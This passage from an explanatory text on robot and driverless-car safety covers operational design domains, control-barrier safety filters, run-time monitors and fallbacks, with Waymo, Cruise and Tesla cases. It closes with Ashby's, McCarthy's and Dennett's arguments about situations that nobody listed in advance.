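A program can check a condition only if it is stated precisely, for example as "at least 100 lux at floor level" rather than "a well-lit corridor". The standard ISO 34503 gives makers of automated vehicles a common list of attributes and a format for stating limits on them. It covers vehicles that drive themselves only within a limited domain, according to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026). A related format, OpenODD, groups the attributes under scenery, environment and dynamic objects, such as vehicles and pedestrians. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) discusses both and stresses the need for clear boundaries.

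For the tray robot, a hospital might write:

| Attribute | To start a trip | To continue | If the limit fails during a trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Second or third floor | Same floors | Stop and call staff |
| Time | 6:00 to 19:30 | Until 20:00 | Go to the nearest parking bay |
| Light at floor level | At least 100 lux | At least 70 lux | Slow down, then park |
| Floor | No cleaning planned on the route | No wheel slip | Brake gently and call staff |
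| Ward | A nurse has accepted the delivery | Nurse still available | Wait outside the ward |

The limits for starting are stricter than those for continuing. If both light limits were 100 lux, a flickering lamp could make the robot stop and start every few seconds.

The writer also has to decide whether to allow things the definition doesn't mention. A restrictive definition lists what is allowed and excludes everything else, while a permissive definition lists what is forbidden and allows the rest. If a helium balloon that neither list mentions drifted along the corridor, the robot would have to stop only under the restrictive definition. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) does not cover permissive definitions. It puts the ISO list into a formal computer language, so that programs can check whether a test scenario stays within the limits and help to generate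 new tests.

The robot's domain describes the conditions it can handle, which may differ from the conditions it will meet. ISO 34503 has a separate term, target operational domain, for the conditions at the intended place of use. If a hospital mops its corridors every evening and the robot's domain includes only dry floors, comparing the two domains shows that the robot will be out of service each evening while the floors are wet.

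Robots that handle objects need limits that a vehicle standard doesn't, such as limits on the weight, softness or slipperiness of something in a gripper. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats driving as a reference for such robots but not a template, because they may receive open-ended instructions and handle objects with uncertain properties. It ties every claim of trustworthiness to a particular robot, task, environment and body of evidence. For service robots, Bensalem and colleagues extend the domain to include permissions and social rules. *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (Rakow, Collenette and colleagues, 2025) similarly specifies which values take priority in a traffic situation and when the vehicle must hand a decision to someone else.

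A list of limits doesn't record how often each condition occurs, and this can make test results misleading. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy. Another who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. If the program will meet four cats for every three dogs, its accuracy in use is

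(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) = 90.7%

Wiesbrock's method, developed for driverless trains, adds such frequencies to the description of the domain. The modeller states how common each value of an attribute is and how attributes depend on one another, as snow depends on temperature. A program then calculates the probability of each combination and draws test cases in those proportions. The tray robot's engineers could instead run extra trials on wet floors, where they need more evidence, and then use the frequencies to calculate the overall failure rate.

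### Limiting an action as the robot moves

A safety filter is a component that changes a proposed action at run time when it would break a stated safety condition. Unlike a mask used in training, it can work with a finished policy that its designers don't understand. One common kind uses a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The filter allows h to fall only slowly when it is small:

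rate of change of h ≥ −k h

Here k is a constant called the gain. For a robot driving towards a wall, h is the distance d to the wall minus a margin m. Since d falls at the robot's speed v, the condition becomes

v ≤ k (d − m)

With a margin of 0.5 m and a gain of 1 per second, a robot 1.5 m from the wall may approach it at no more than 1 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 1 m/s. If the policy outputs 0.8 m/s, the filter leaves it unchanged, and if it outputs 2 m/s, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. At 1 m from the wall, the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at 0.6 m it is 0.1 m/s. A robot that always drives at the limit gets ever closer to the margin but never crosses it. Polly set its speed with the same formula, but a filter uses it only as an upper limit.

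The result holds only if the robot can brake hard enough. To follow the falling limit from 1 m/s, the robot must at first slow down by 1 m/s every second. A heavily loaded robot that can lose only 0.25 m/s every second needs 2 m to stop, so it hits the wall. With a gain of 0.5 and a top speed of 0.5 m/s, the same robot could brake hard enough to follow the limit.

The formula changes if the obstacle moves. For a person walking towards the robot at speed u,

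v ≤ k (d − m) − u

Suppose the person is 1.5 m away and walks at 1.2 m/s. The limit is then 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 m/s, so the robot must back away at 0.2 m/s or faster. If a parked bed stands 0.5 m behind the robot, exactly at the margin, the condition for the bed forbids the backward movement that the condition for the person requires, so no allowed action remains.

The filter's calculation then has no solution, so the designer must have decided beforehand what the robot will do. The filter could relax the less important condition and let the robot creep towards the bed. It could choose the action that breaks both conditions by the smallest amount. Or it could hand control to a separate program that stops the robot and sounds a warning. All three options give up part of the original guarantee. The designer can make this situation rarer by having the robot keep more space behind it or check for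 a way out before it enters a narrow passage.

### Monitors and fallbacks

A run-time monitor is a program that checks a robot's behaviour and surroundings against written conditions while the robot works. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes monitors for a robot arm designed to catch space debris. Engineers wrote 20 requirements, including ones on the choice of grasping point, the place of contact and the force, in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning. When the engineers deliberately introduced faults, the monitors detected them. Tests on real hardware exposed problems with requirements that the robot had appeared to meet in simulation.

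A fallback is what the robot does when it can't continue its normal operation. For an automated vehicle, the fallback should end in a minimal risk condition, which means the vehicle is stable and stopped. A car might do this by pulling onto the hard shoulder. It has to manage this with whatever still works, so a car with a failed camera needs another way to find the shoulder. Engineers developed a fallback for an inspection drone in a mine, where satellite positioning doesn't work, in which the drone retraces its route and lands.

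Stopping at once can be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of robots that are balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. A humanoid that cuts power to its motors falls over and may hit the person who set off the alarm. It may have to put down its load and sit before it cuts power. Even the tray robot shouldn't stop in a lift doorway.

A fallback can also come in stages. In Bensalem and colleagues' scheme, the monitor can reduce the robot's autonomy, restrict its actions and shorten the time it may work before the next check. The robot in a dim corridor might first have to slow down, then stop passing people, and finally park.

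Monitors can check only the conditions that someone has written down, such as light levels and distances. Engineers therefore also use detectors that raise an alarm when the sensor readings look unlike the training data. Bensalem and colleagues point out that these detectors don't establish whether the robot has left its domain. A new poster on the wall may set off an alarm although it is harmless, and a thin film of water may go undetected because it looks like dry floor.

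A detector can raise false alarms and miss real cases, and its threshold trades one error for the other. Suppose that a robot leaves its domain on 50 of 10,000 trips:

| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Missed-case rate | Needless stops | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 2% | 10% | 199 | 5 |
| Strict | 10% | 2% | 995 | 1 |

These rates are invented, but they show why both numbers matter. The strict detector misses four fewer cases but causes 796 more needless stops, and staff may start dismissing every alarm without looking.

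The rates must also refer to the right unit. A detector that examines 15 images a second and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of them interrupts the robot about once every 67 seconds. The designer could require five alarms in a row, but this delays a real alarm by about a third of a second, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 33 cm.

### When perception has failed

Any monitor that relies on the robot's sensors can fail to stop the robot at the boundary of its domain, because the perception needed to detect the boundary may itself have failed. When a plain obstacle matched the carpet in brightness, Polly's camera recorded no edge between them, so a monitor using the same images would also have reported clear floor.

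This is the same problem as the two identical corridors. If a state inside the domain and a state outside it produce the same observation, a monitor that uses only that observation must classify both the same way, however much training or computing power it has.

One response is to add a sensor that works differently. A camera and a laser rangefinder may both miss a glass door, but ultrasound bounces off it. The extra sensor can be simple, because the monitor may need only one bit from it. If each of two sensors misses an obstacle once in 1,000 trips, and the misses are independent, both miss it once in a million trips. But the two may fail together. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that duplicate parts can depend on the same software, calibration, communication link or power supply. If a shared fault disables both sensors on one trip in 10,000, both miss the obstacle about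 once in 10,000 trips, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

Cautious thresholds help when the designer knows how wrong a reading can be. If a reading of 1.5 m to the wall may be off by 0.2 m, the filter can use 1.3 m, which lowers the speed limit from 1 m/s to 0.8 m/s. The monitor can also stop the robot when a reading is missing or frozen. This caution makes the robot slower and less available, and it doesn't protect against a sensor that reports a wrong value with no sign of trouble.

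The information can also come from outside the robot. In Kiva's warehouse, staff marked off an area for the electrician, so no robot had to recognise a person. A hospital's cleaning schedule can indicate a wet floor that the robot's camera can't see, and a remote operator may notice smoke in a video image. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that human intervention offers limited protection if the problem is noticed too late, or if the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. If an operator takes ten seconds to respond, a robot moving at 1 m/s travels another 10 metres. The link to the operator can also fail, so the robot should keep going only while it receives a regular signal, and it must be able to stop safely without one.

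Engineers can sometimes enforce a condition physically, so the robot doesn't have to detect a violation. A fence keeps people away from a welding robot, and a switch on the gate cuts the power if somebody opens it. A hospital can close a door to keep the tray robot out of a wet corridor. A driverless taxi has no such barrier between it and a flooded street, so it depends much more on its sensors and on people monitoring it remotely.

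## Driverless taxis and the edges of a restricted domain

A taxi company can choose which streets its driverless cars use, but it can't close them to other traffic. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has tested on a large scale how far restriction works on such open streets. It started in a small area and has gradually expanded it.

The limits on driverless taxis concern place, roads and weather. Waymo's cars carry passengers only inside service areas that the company has mapped. At least until the end of 2024, they also stayed off freeways when nobody was at the wheel. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found that 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the same cities happened on freeways. Waymo (2023) described regular software updates that let the whole fleet handle heavier fog and rain.

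Within these limits, Waymo controls only its own cars. Other people can still run red lights, park across a lane or let off fireworks in the road. In the equations for the robot's loop, Waymo has narrowed the range of the state s but has done little to limit w, the events that the robot doesn't cause.

### Opening a city in stages

Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023. In each city it began with very little driving:

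| City | Driverless miles in the opening year | In 2024 | In total, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 74,000 | 20.9 million | 92.1 million |
| San Francisco | 70,000 | 13.5 million | 82.4 million |
| Los Angeles | 140,000 | 5.0 million | 67.1 million |

By 2026 the stages followed one another much faster, as in San Diego. Holt reported on 8 July in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities* (2026) that Waymo would remove the human supervisors from its cars there and in Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. State regulators approved a San Diego service in mid-August, according to Sinkewicz's *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (2026). At the start of September, Waymo began admitting people who had signed up, which brought the number of cities with public service to 14, as Compton reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service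 to 3 major US cities* (2026).

On 14 October, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in San Diego with the app could order a ride. Two weeks later, Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026) that Waymo was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, including San Diego.

Expanding the service one step at a time helps engineers find faults, because if the cars start to behave badly just after a change of area, the engineers know where to look first. They can also go back a step. Waymo suspended its freeway service because of trouble in construction zones and recalled 3,900 cars, according to The Next Web's *Robotaxis are scaling faster than they can fix the problems*. Roadworks can shift lanes away from where the map shows them, so a mapped freeway with roadworks may be outside the conditions the engineers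 planned for.

The domain sometimes changes without a decision by the company. Waymo added Denver to its service in September, and it snows there in winter. The cities in Waymo's published crash comparison get little snow.

### The crash record

Waymo publishes comparisons of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company drove more than a third of those miles in the final six months. The second column below is an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

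| Crashes in which someone was hurt | Human drivers (estimate) | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |
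| Serious injury or death, all types | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |

Waymo does least well in rear-end crashes, probably in large part because of other drivers. A car can keep its distance from the vehicle ahead but has little control over the one behind. In an earlier, smaller dataset, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

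Waymo shows 95% confidence intervals on its charts, and readers can estimate their width from the crash counts. With 3 serious crashes against an expected 58, the interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%, if we treat the human rate as exact. For all injury crashes, it runs from about 79% to 85%. Chance can't explain differences this large, so any serious doubt has to be about the comparison with human drivers.

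Results for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15% chance of no serious crashes (e^(−1.9) = 0.15), so Atlanta's result is poor evidence on its own. Most of the 14 cities open by September are not in the comparison.

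Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. At the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million non-freeway miles.

### Matching the human drivers to the roads

A fair comparison needs human drivers on similar roads. Waymo's researchers built theirs in three steps:

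1. They took police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaving out freeways.
2. They raised the number of injury crashes, because by a national estimate 32% of them never reach the police.
3. They weighted each part of a city by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

The third step can make a large difference. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is then 2.8 crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars do 70% of their driving in the centre, their crash rate should be compared with a human rate of (0.7 × 6) + (0.3 × 2) = 4.8.

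Without the second step, the human rate falls from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.56, but Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be about 74% lower.

Teoh and colleagues could not match Waymo's driving with human driving by time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes they studied happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo.

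Waymo's staff did this work, though they have published the method in peer-reviewed journals and anyone can download the data. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, provide a more independent check. Their study covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024.

The researchers' main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report every scrape, while people don't call the police about a scratched bumper. So they read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases without a majority. They judged that only 22% of the incidents in their final sample, which included other companies' cars, were certainly or possibly worth reporting.

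Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is 68% fewer, with a 95% interval from 60% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, very close to Waymo's own figure. The study is inconclusive on collisions with cyclists. Waymo's cars had three, slightly more than the human rate would predict, and the interval runs from 62% fewer to nearly four times as many.

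The two studies differ most over San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate there at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The allowance for unreported crashes explains only a small part of this gap. Most of the rest probably arises because Teoh and colleagues used the average for the whole urban area and did not weight it towards the busy districts where Waymo's cars do much of their driving. Their method gives a reduction in injury crashes of about 76% in the city, compared with 90% by Waymo's method. Both reductions are large, but the size depends heavily on which human drivers Waymo's cars are compared with.

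Critics also object that the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so beating it doesn't make a car as safe as an attentive driver. They add that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that its cars show a similar reduction in crashes that set off airbags, which inflate whether or not anyone is inside. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on mapped urban roads.

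Data on insurance claims partly address the first objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the average driver and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety equipment, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Waymo collaborated on that study too.

All of these studies count collisions or the resulting claims, so they don't include cases where a robotaxi blocks a fire engine or drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

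### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes red lights and extends a stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for school buses. Waymo explained the problem to the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The cars had detected the buses, but an older rule in their software required them to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to clear the way, while children might still be crossing. The rules to stop for school buses and to keep out of their way are each sensible alone, like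 the kitchen robot's skills of putting down a cloth and switching on a hob.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software prioritizes waiting for the bus over keeping out of its way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by this fault.

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses. The Robot Report describes a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, which had recorded 19 cases. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo had assured the district that new software would solve the problem.

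In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents it had counted came after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The update could still have greatly reduced the rate of incidents, because the original fault lasted only about two months and Waymo's cars drove far more miles in the longer period that followed. The total is not public, so outsiders cannot calculate the rate. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

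Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, argues more generally in *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning* that the public usually has only a company's word that it has fixed a problem. The school bus case supports this point, because people learned from a school district's cameras and from federal investigators that the trouble had continued.

An earlier recall involved perception more directly. Before a software update, Waymo's cars had hit chains, gates and similar barriers, though nobody was hurt. Waymo attributed the collisions to how its software detected or responded to such objects, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*.

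### Asking a person

One of the later school bus cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up children and asked Waymo's remote assistance staff, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus.

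Remote assistance staff answer questions about sensor data or suggest what the car should do next, but the software does the driving. Waymo uses them for difficult or uncommon situations and says they are one reason it has been able to grow safely. It also cites an outside audit of the programme. But its explanation doesn't include how often the cars send requests for help, which outsiders need to know to judge how much the safety record depends on these staff. Outsiders can't determine this from the federal crash database either, because it puts remote advice and remote driving in a single category.

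If the employee in Austin wrongly answers yes, the car waits a minute longer than it had to, but if the employee wrongly answers no, it drives past children. A designer could therefore let the car act on a yes at once but require a second person to confirm a no. That would slow the service slightly and catch most careless errors, but not errors caused by a camera image that misleads both people.

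Human help also runs short when many cars need it at once. Suppose that 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds. This keeps about eight employees busy on average, so a staff of 20 can easily cope. If something makes every car ask ten questions an hour, the work needs about 83 employees. The 20 on duty can answer only 2,400 of the 10,000 questions each hour, and cars without an answer wait in the road.

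In December 2025, a power cut put out the traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes requested confirmation first, and as the requests piled up, cars stood at junctions waiting for answers. A Fortune headline attributed the chaos to a likely failure of operational management. Waymo said it would send its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less delay.

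The cars can easily handle a dark traffic light. The trouble arose because hundreds of lights went dark at once and the whole fleet relied on the same software and the same helpers. When people drive through a power cut, some hesitate and others don't, but cars running copies of one policy tend to hesitate together, just as two sensors can fail together when they share a power supply.

### Crowds, fireworks and fire engines

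Waymo's fleet got stuck again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people watched fireworks on San Francisco's waterfront. As the crowd went home, the cars blocked junctions and held up some drivers for more than three hours. Small (2026) also reports, in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*, that at least two cars drove over exploding fireworks and one of them caught fire. Dozens of cars stalled in the traffic and several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026).

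A camera may not recognise a lit firework on the road, but the date of the display was known in advance, so Waymo could have closed part of its service area for the evening, as Kiva's staff closed off part of the warehouse floor for an electrician. It could also have kept cars with low batteries away. These simple restrictions would have cost the company an evening's fares in one district.

Emergencies happen without such notice. NHTSA has found a "clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with first responders, according to The Next Web. At the scene of a fire, the ordinary rules of the road may not apply for an hour. A police officer's wave overrides a green light, and a hose across the lane means the street is closed. A car that can't interpret the scene usually stops, which protects its passengers but may block an ambulance.

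All of these events become more frequent as the fleet grows. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove roughly half a million miles a day. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles about every 20 days, while a person who drives 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 830 years. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes the result as a steady run of unexpected situations that the cars have no script for.

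That is partly a downside of success. The company learns of a rare problem within weeks and can correct it in every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately. But engineers who correct one problem at a time may never correct them all, and bystanders suffer some of the consequences of each problem they discover.

### The Cruise collision

The most serious failure of a driverless taxi's fallback involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car. Cruise later hired a law firm and an engineering firm to investigate. Their report, published in January 2024, and Cruise's recall notice give this sequence:

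1. The Cruise car braked, but it hit the pedestrian, who ended up underneath it. The car stopped.
2. The software registered a collision but wrongly classified it as an impact on the car's side.
3. For a side impact, the programmed response was to pull over out of the traffic.
4. The car drove about 20 feet (6 metres) towards the kerb, reaching nearly 8 miles an hour, and dragged the pedestrian along.
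5. It then detected that something was wrong with its own movement and stopped for good.

The pedestrian's legs stayed in view of one of the car's cameras throughout. The software briefly detected them but didn't classify them as a person or track them. So the car acted on a description that lacked information its sensors had captured.

After most side impacts, pulling over is a reasonable way to reach a minimal risk condition because a car that stays in its lane may cause a second crash, but it is a terrible response when a person is under the car. The software put both situations in one category, so the car responded to both the same way, like the robot in the two identical corridors.

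To pull over safely, the car also needed the road to be clear underneath it as well as beside it. A human driver who had just felt the impact would probably have got out to look. Cruise's car had no equivalent check between stopping and moving again.

Cruise stopped its driverless service that month and changed the software so cars would stay where they were after such a collision. Teoh and colleagues list the crash as one of two that shut down a company's driverless programme. The other was in 2018, when an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

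Staying put can also be dangerous, as when robotaxis held up traffic on 4 July. The response to a collision in Santa Monica, California, suggests a better sequence. A Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a nine-year-old child near a school. The child fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The car stopped almost at once and stayed in its lane. A remote employee called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the side of the road, according to the NTSB, so a person took part in the decision to move again. This method depends on someone answering promptly, which is hard to guarantee during a power cut.

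### Tesla's cameras

Tesla, Waymo's best-known competitor, restricts its cars' inputs more tightly. Its robotaxis use only cameras, while Waymo's also use other kinds of sensor, including laser rangefinders. Waymo argues that driverless cars need several kinds to be safe at scale, according to BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch*. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, but it is sound in principle, because low sun can blind a camera, as it blinded Polly's, while a laser rangefinder supplies its own light. The case for using only cameras is that they are cheap, people drive mostly by sight, and fewer sensors means fewer parts to calibrate and maintain.

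Nobody can list every situation in a city that cameras alone might confuse, so the evidence has to come from the road.

Tesla's service is newer and smaller. By July 2026 the company had certified its own system in Texas as Level 4, which means driverless within stated limits, and had started a service in Miami, according to EVwire's *Robotaxi newsletter report 6*. dshr (2026), a technology blogger, calculated that Tesla's robotaxis crash six times as often as ordinary taxis, even with a safety driver on board. The figure is rough because it relies on a 2006 newspaper article for the finding that taxi and livery drivers crash a third less often than other drivers, and it may compare minor robotaxi incidents with human crashes serious enough to report. Still, it suggests that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than human drivers, while every study of Waymo has found the opposite for its cars.

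Better evidence requires better mileage data, since crash counts can't be converted into rates without it. Teoh and colleagues had to limit their comparison to Waymo because other companies publish little or nothing about how far their driverless cars travel, and no national rule requires them to.

In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate on similar roads, Tesla would need about 3 / 0.21 = 14 million driverless miles without such a crash, by the rule of three. Waymo's cars drove more than twice that distance in 2024.

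## Situations nobody listed: the case for broader robots

Driverless taxis often get into trouble in situations nobody prepared them for, such as fireworks exploding on the road. Engineers can write a response after each event, but older arguments from cybernetics, artificial intelligence and philosophy suggest that they will never cover every situation. If so, a robot that works among people needs broad competence, and restricting its inputs and actions only delays its failures. These arguments are largely sound, but each depends on a premise that engineers can make false in a warehouse but usually not in a family home.

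### Twelve shelves and three release heights

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, described regulation as a game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). The world produces a disturbance, the regulator responds, and a table gives the outcome for each combination. Regulation means keeping something much the same whatever happens, so Ashby worked out the smallest number of different outcomes a regulator can achieve.

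Suppose that a robot puts parcels on shelves at 12 heights, from 10 to 120 cm. It can let go of a parcel at only three heights, and the parcel falls the rest of the way:

| Height of the shelf | Release height | Distance the parcel falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30 or 40 cm | 40 cm | 30, 20, 10 or 0 cm |
| 50, 60, 70 or 80 cm | 80 cm | 30, 20, 10 or 0 cm |
| 90, 100, 110 or 120 cm | 120 cm | 30, 20, 10 or 0 cm |

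The 12 shelves lead to four different falls, and no other set of three release heights would give fewer. From any one release height, every shelf gives a different fall. A particular fall can therefore occur only once for each release height, or three times in all, so 12 shelves produce at least 12 / 3 = 4 different falls. For D disturbances and R responses, Ashby's law of requisite variety is

number of different outcomes ≥ D / R

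To make every parcel fall the same distance, the robot would need 12 release heights.

The robot would also have to sense which shelf it faces. If its only sensor detects whether the shelf is above or below 65 cm, a fixed rule can use at most two release heights, even if the arm can reach more, so the parcels fall at least six different distances. Ashby showed that a regulator can't remove more variety than its inputs carry. Removing a sensor can therefore limit a robot as much as removing actions.

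The law is a theorem about tables, so no invention can break it. But it counts outcomes and doesn't measure how bad they are. With release heights of 100, 110 and 120 cm, the robot could also limit itself to four different falls, but these would be 0, 30, 60 and 90 cm.

The law also assumes that a given response has a different outcome for each disturbance, but many useful actions don't. Goldberg's gripper turns a rectangle from any starting angle to one of four angles with one squeeze and no sensor. Ashby allowed for such cases by reducing the lower limit to D / (kR) when a response can give the same outcome for up to k disturbances. He also contrasted a fencer, who must watch and parry every thrust, with a tortoise, whose shell blocks many kinds of blow without any response. Padding on the shelves would work like the shell. If it kept every parcel from breaking in a fall of 30 cm, the robot's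 three release heights would be enough.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, objects that a bacterium finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. The example shows how far simple behaviour can go, but counting only two actions understates the bacterium's options, because ten moves allow 2^10 = 1,024 sequences and the bacterium can correct a bad move with the next one.

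Some regulators detect a disturbance only through the error it causes. A thermostat on a water bath detects a cold flask only after the water has begun to cool. It can't keep the temperature perfectly constant, because it acts only on errors, but it can use small errors to prevent large ones. Roomba's bumper works the same way, which is fine because touching a chair leg does no harm, but a car can't rely on collisions to detect obstacles.

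Nobody can count the disturbances in a street or a home, so a designer can't use Ashby's law to calculate how many responses a robot needs. But the law still implies that if two events call for different responses, the robot needs both responses and a way to tell the events apart. Cruise's car lacked a way to tell such events apart when it treated a person underneath it as an ordinary side impact.

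### Bridges, leaks and missing oars

Somebody has to write the rows of Ashby's table, but the computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Circumscription* (1980), doubted that anyone could write them all. His example was a rule for crossing a river by rowing boat. The boat needs oars and rowlocks, which must be unbroken and fit each other. Adding more conditions soon makes the rule almost impossible to apply, yet anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

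McCarthy illustrated it with a puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A computer can describe the situation with just the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. That allows at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 states, and one solution takes 11 crossings. McCarthy then imagined someone who suggests walking to a bridge, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If you exclude bridges, this person suggests a helicopter, and then rejects the official solution because the boat might leak or a sea monster might swallow it.

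McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, lets a program assume that nothing will stop the boat except things whose existence follows from the facts it already has. If someone later adds the fact that the boat leaks, the program withdraws its conclusion. Ordinary logic doesn't permit this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when someone adds more. McCarthy noted that people treat the assumption as certain in puzzles, but that in life it is only "a rule of conjecture".

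When engineers fence off a welding cell, it contains almost nothing except what they put there, so a program can safely act as if its list of the contents were complete. In a hospital corridor, that assumption is a guess. A permissive operational design domain depends on the guess, while a restrictive one instead requires the robot to detect things that nobody described to it, such as a drifting balloon.

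Testing partly makes up for the lack of a complete list of hazards, because failures counted over thousands of trips include those from causes the engineers never thought of. McCarthy argued that probabilities don't solve the problem, since people don't normally think of the sea monster at all, let alone estimate its likelihood. That is a good objection to adding up separate estimates for each hazard, but a much weaker one to using an overall failure rate measured on the road, provided future conditions resemble those of the test.

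### The robot that ignored too slowly

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett told a story about a similar difficulty, in which a robot has to foresee the effects of its own actions. The robot, R1, needs its spare battery, which is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has that information. It pulls the wagon out of the room without working out that this will also move the bomb.

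The designers build a second robot, R1D1, that works out the side effects of its plans. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still sitting outside the room, "busily ignoring some thousands of implications", when its bomb explodes too.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this the frame problem, after the frame axioms in early planning programs. These stated what an action leaves unchanged, for example that a blue block is still blue after someone moves it. With 50 properties and 20 kinds of action, a programmer might need up to 1,000 frame axioms. Dennett observed that an early version of Shakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI, could go through them all because its world was so simple and sterile. Restricting Shakey's world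 made the list short enough to use, though it didn't solve the problem in general.

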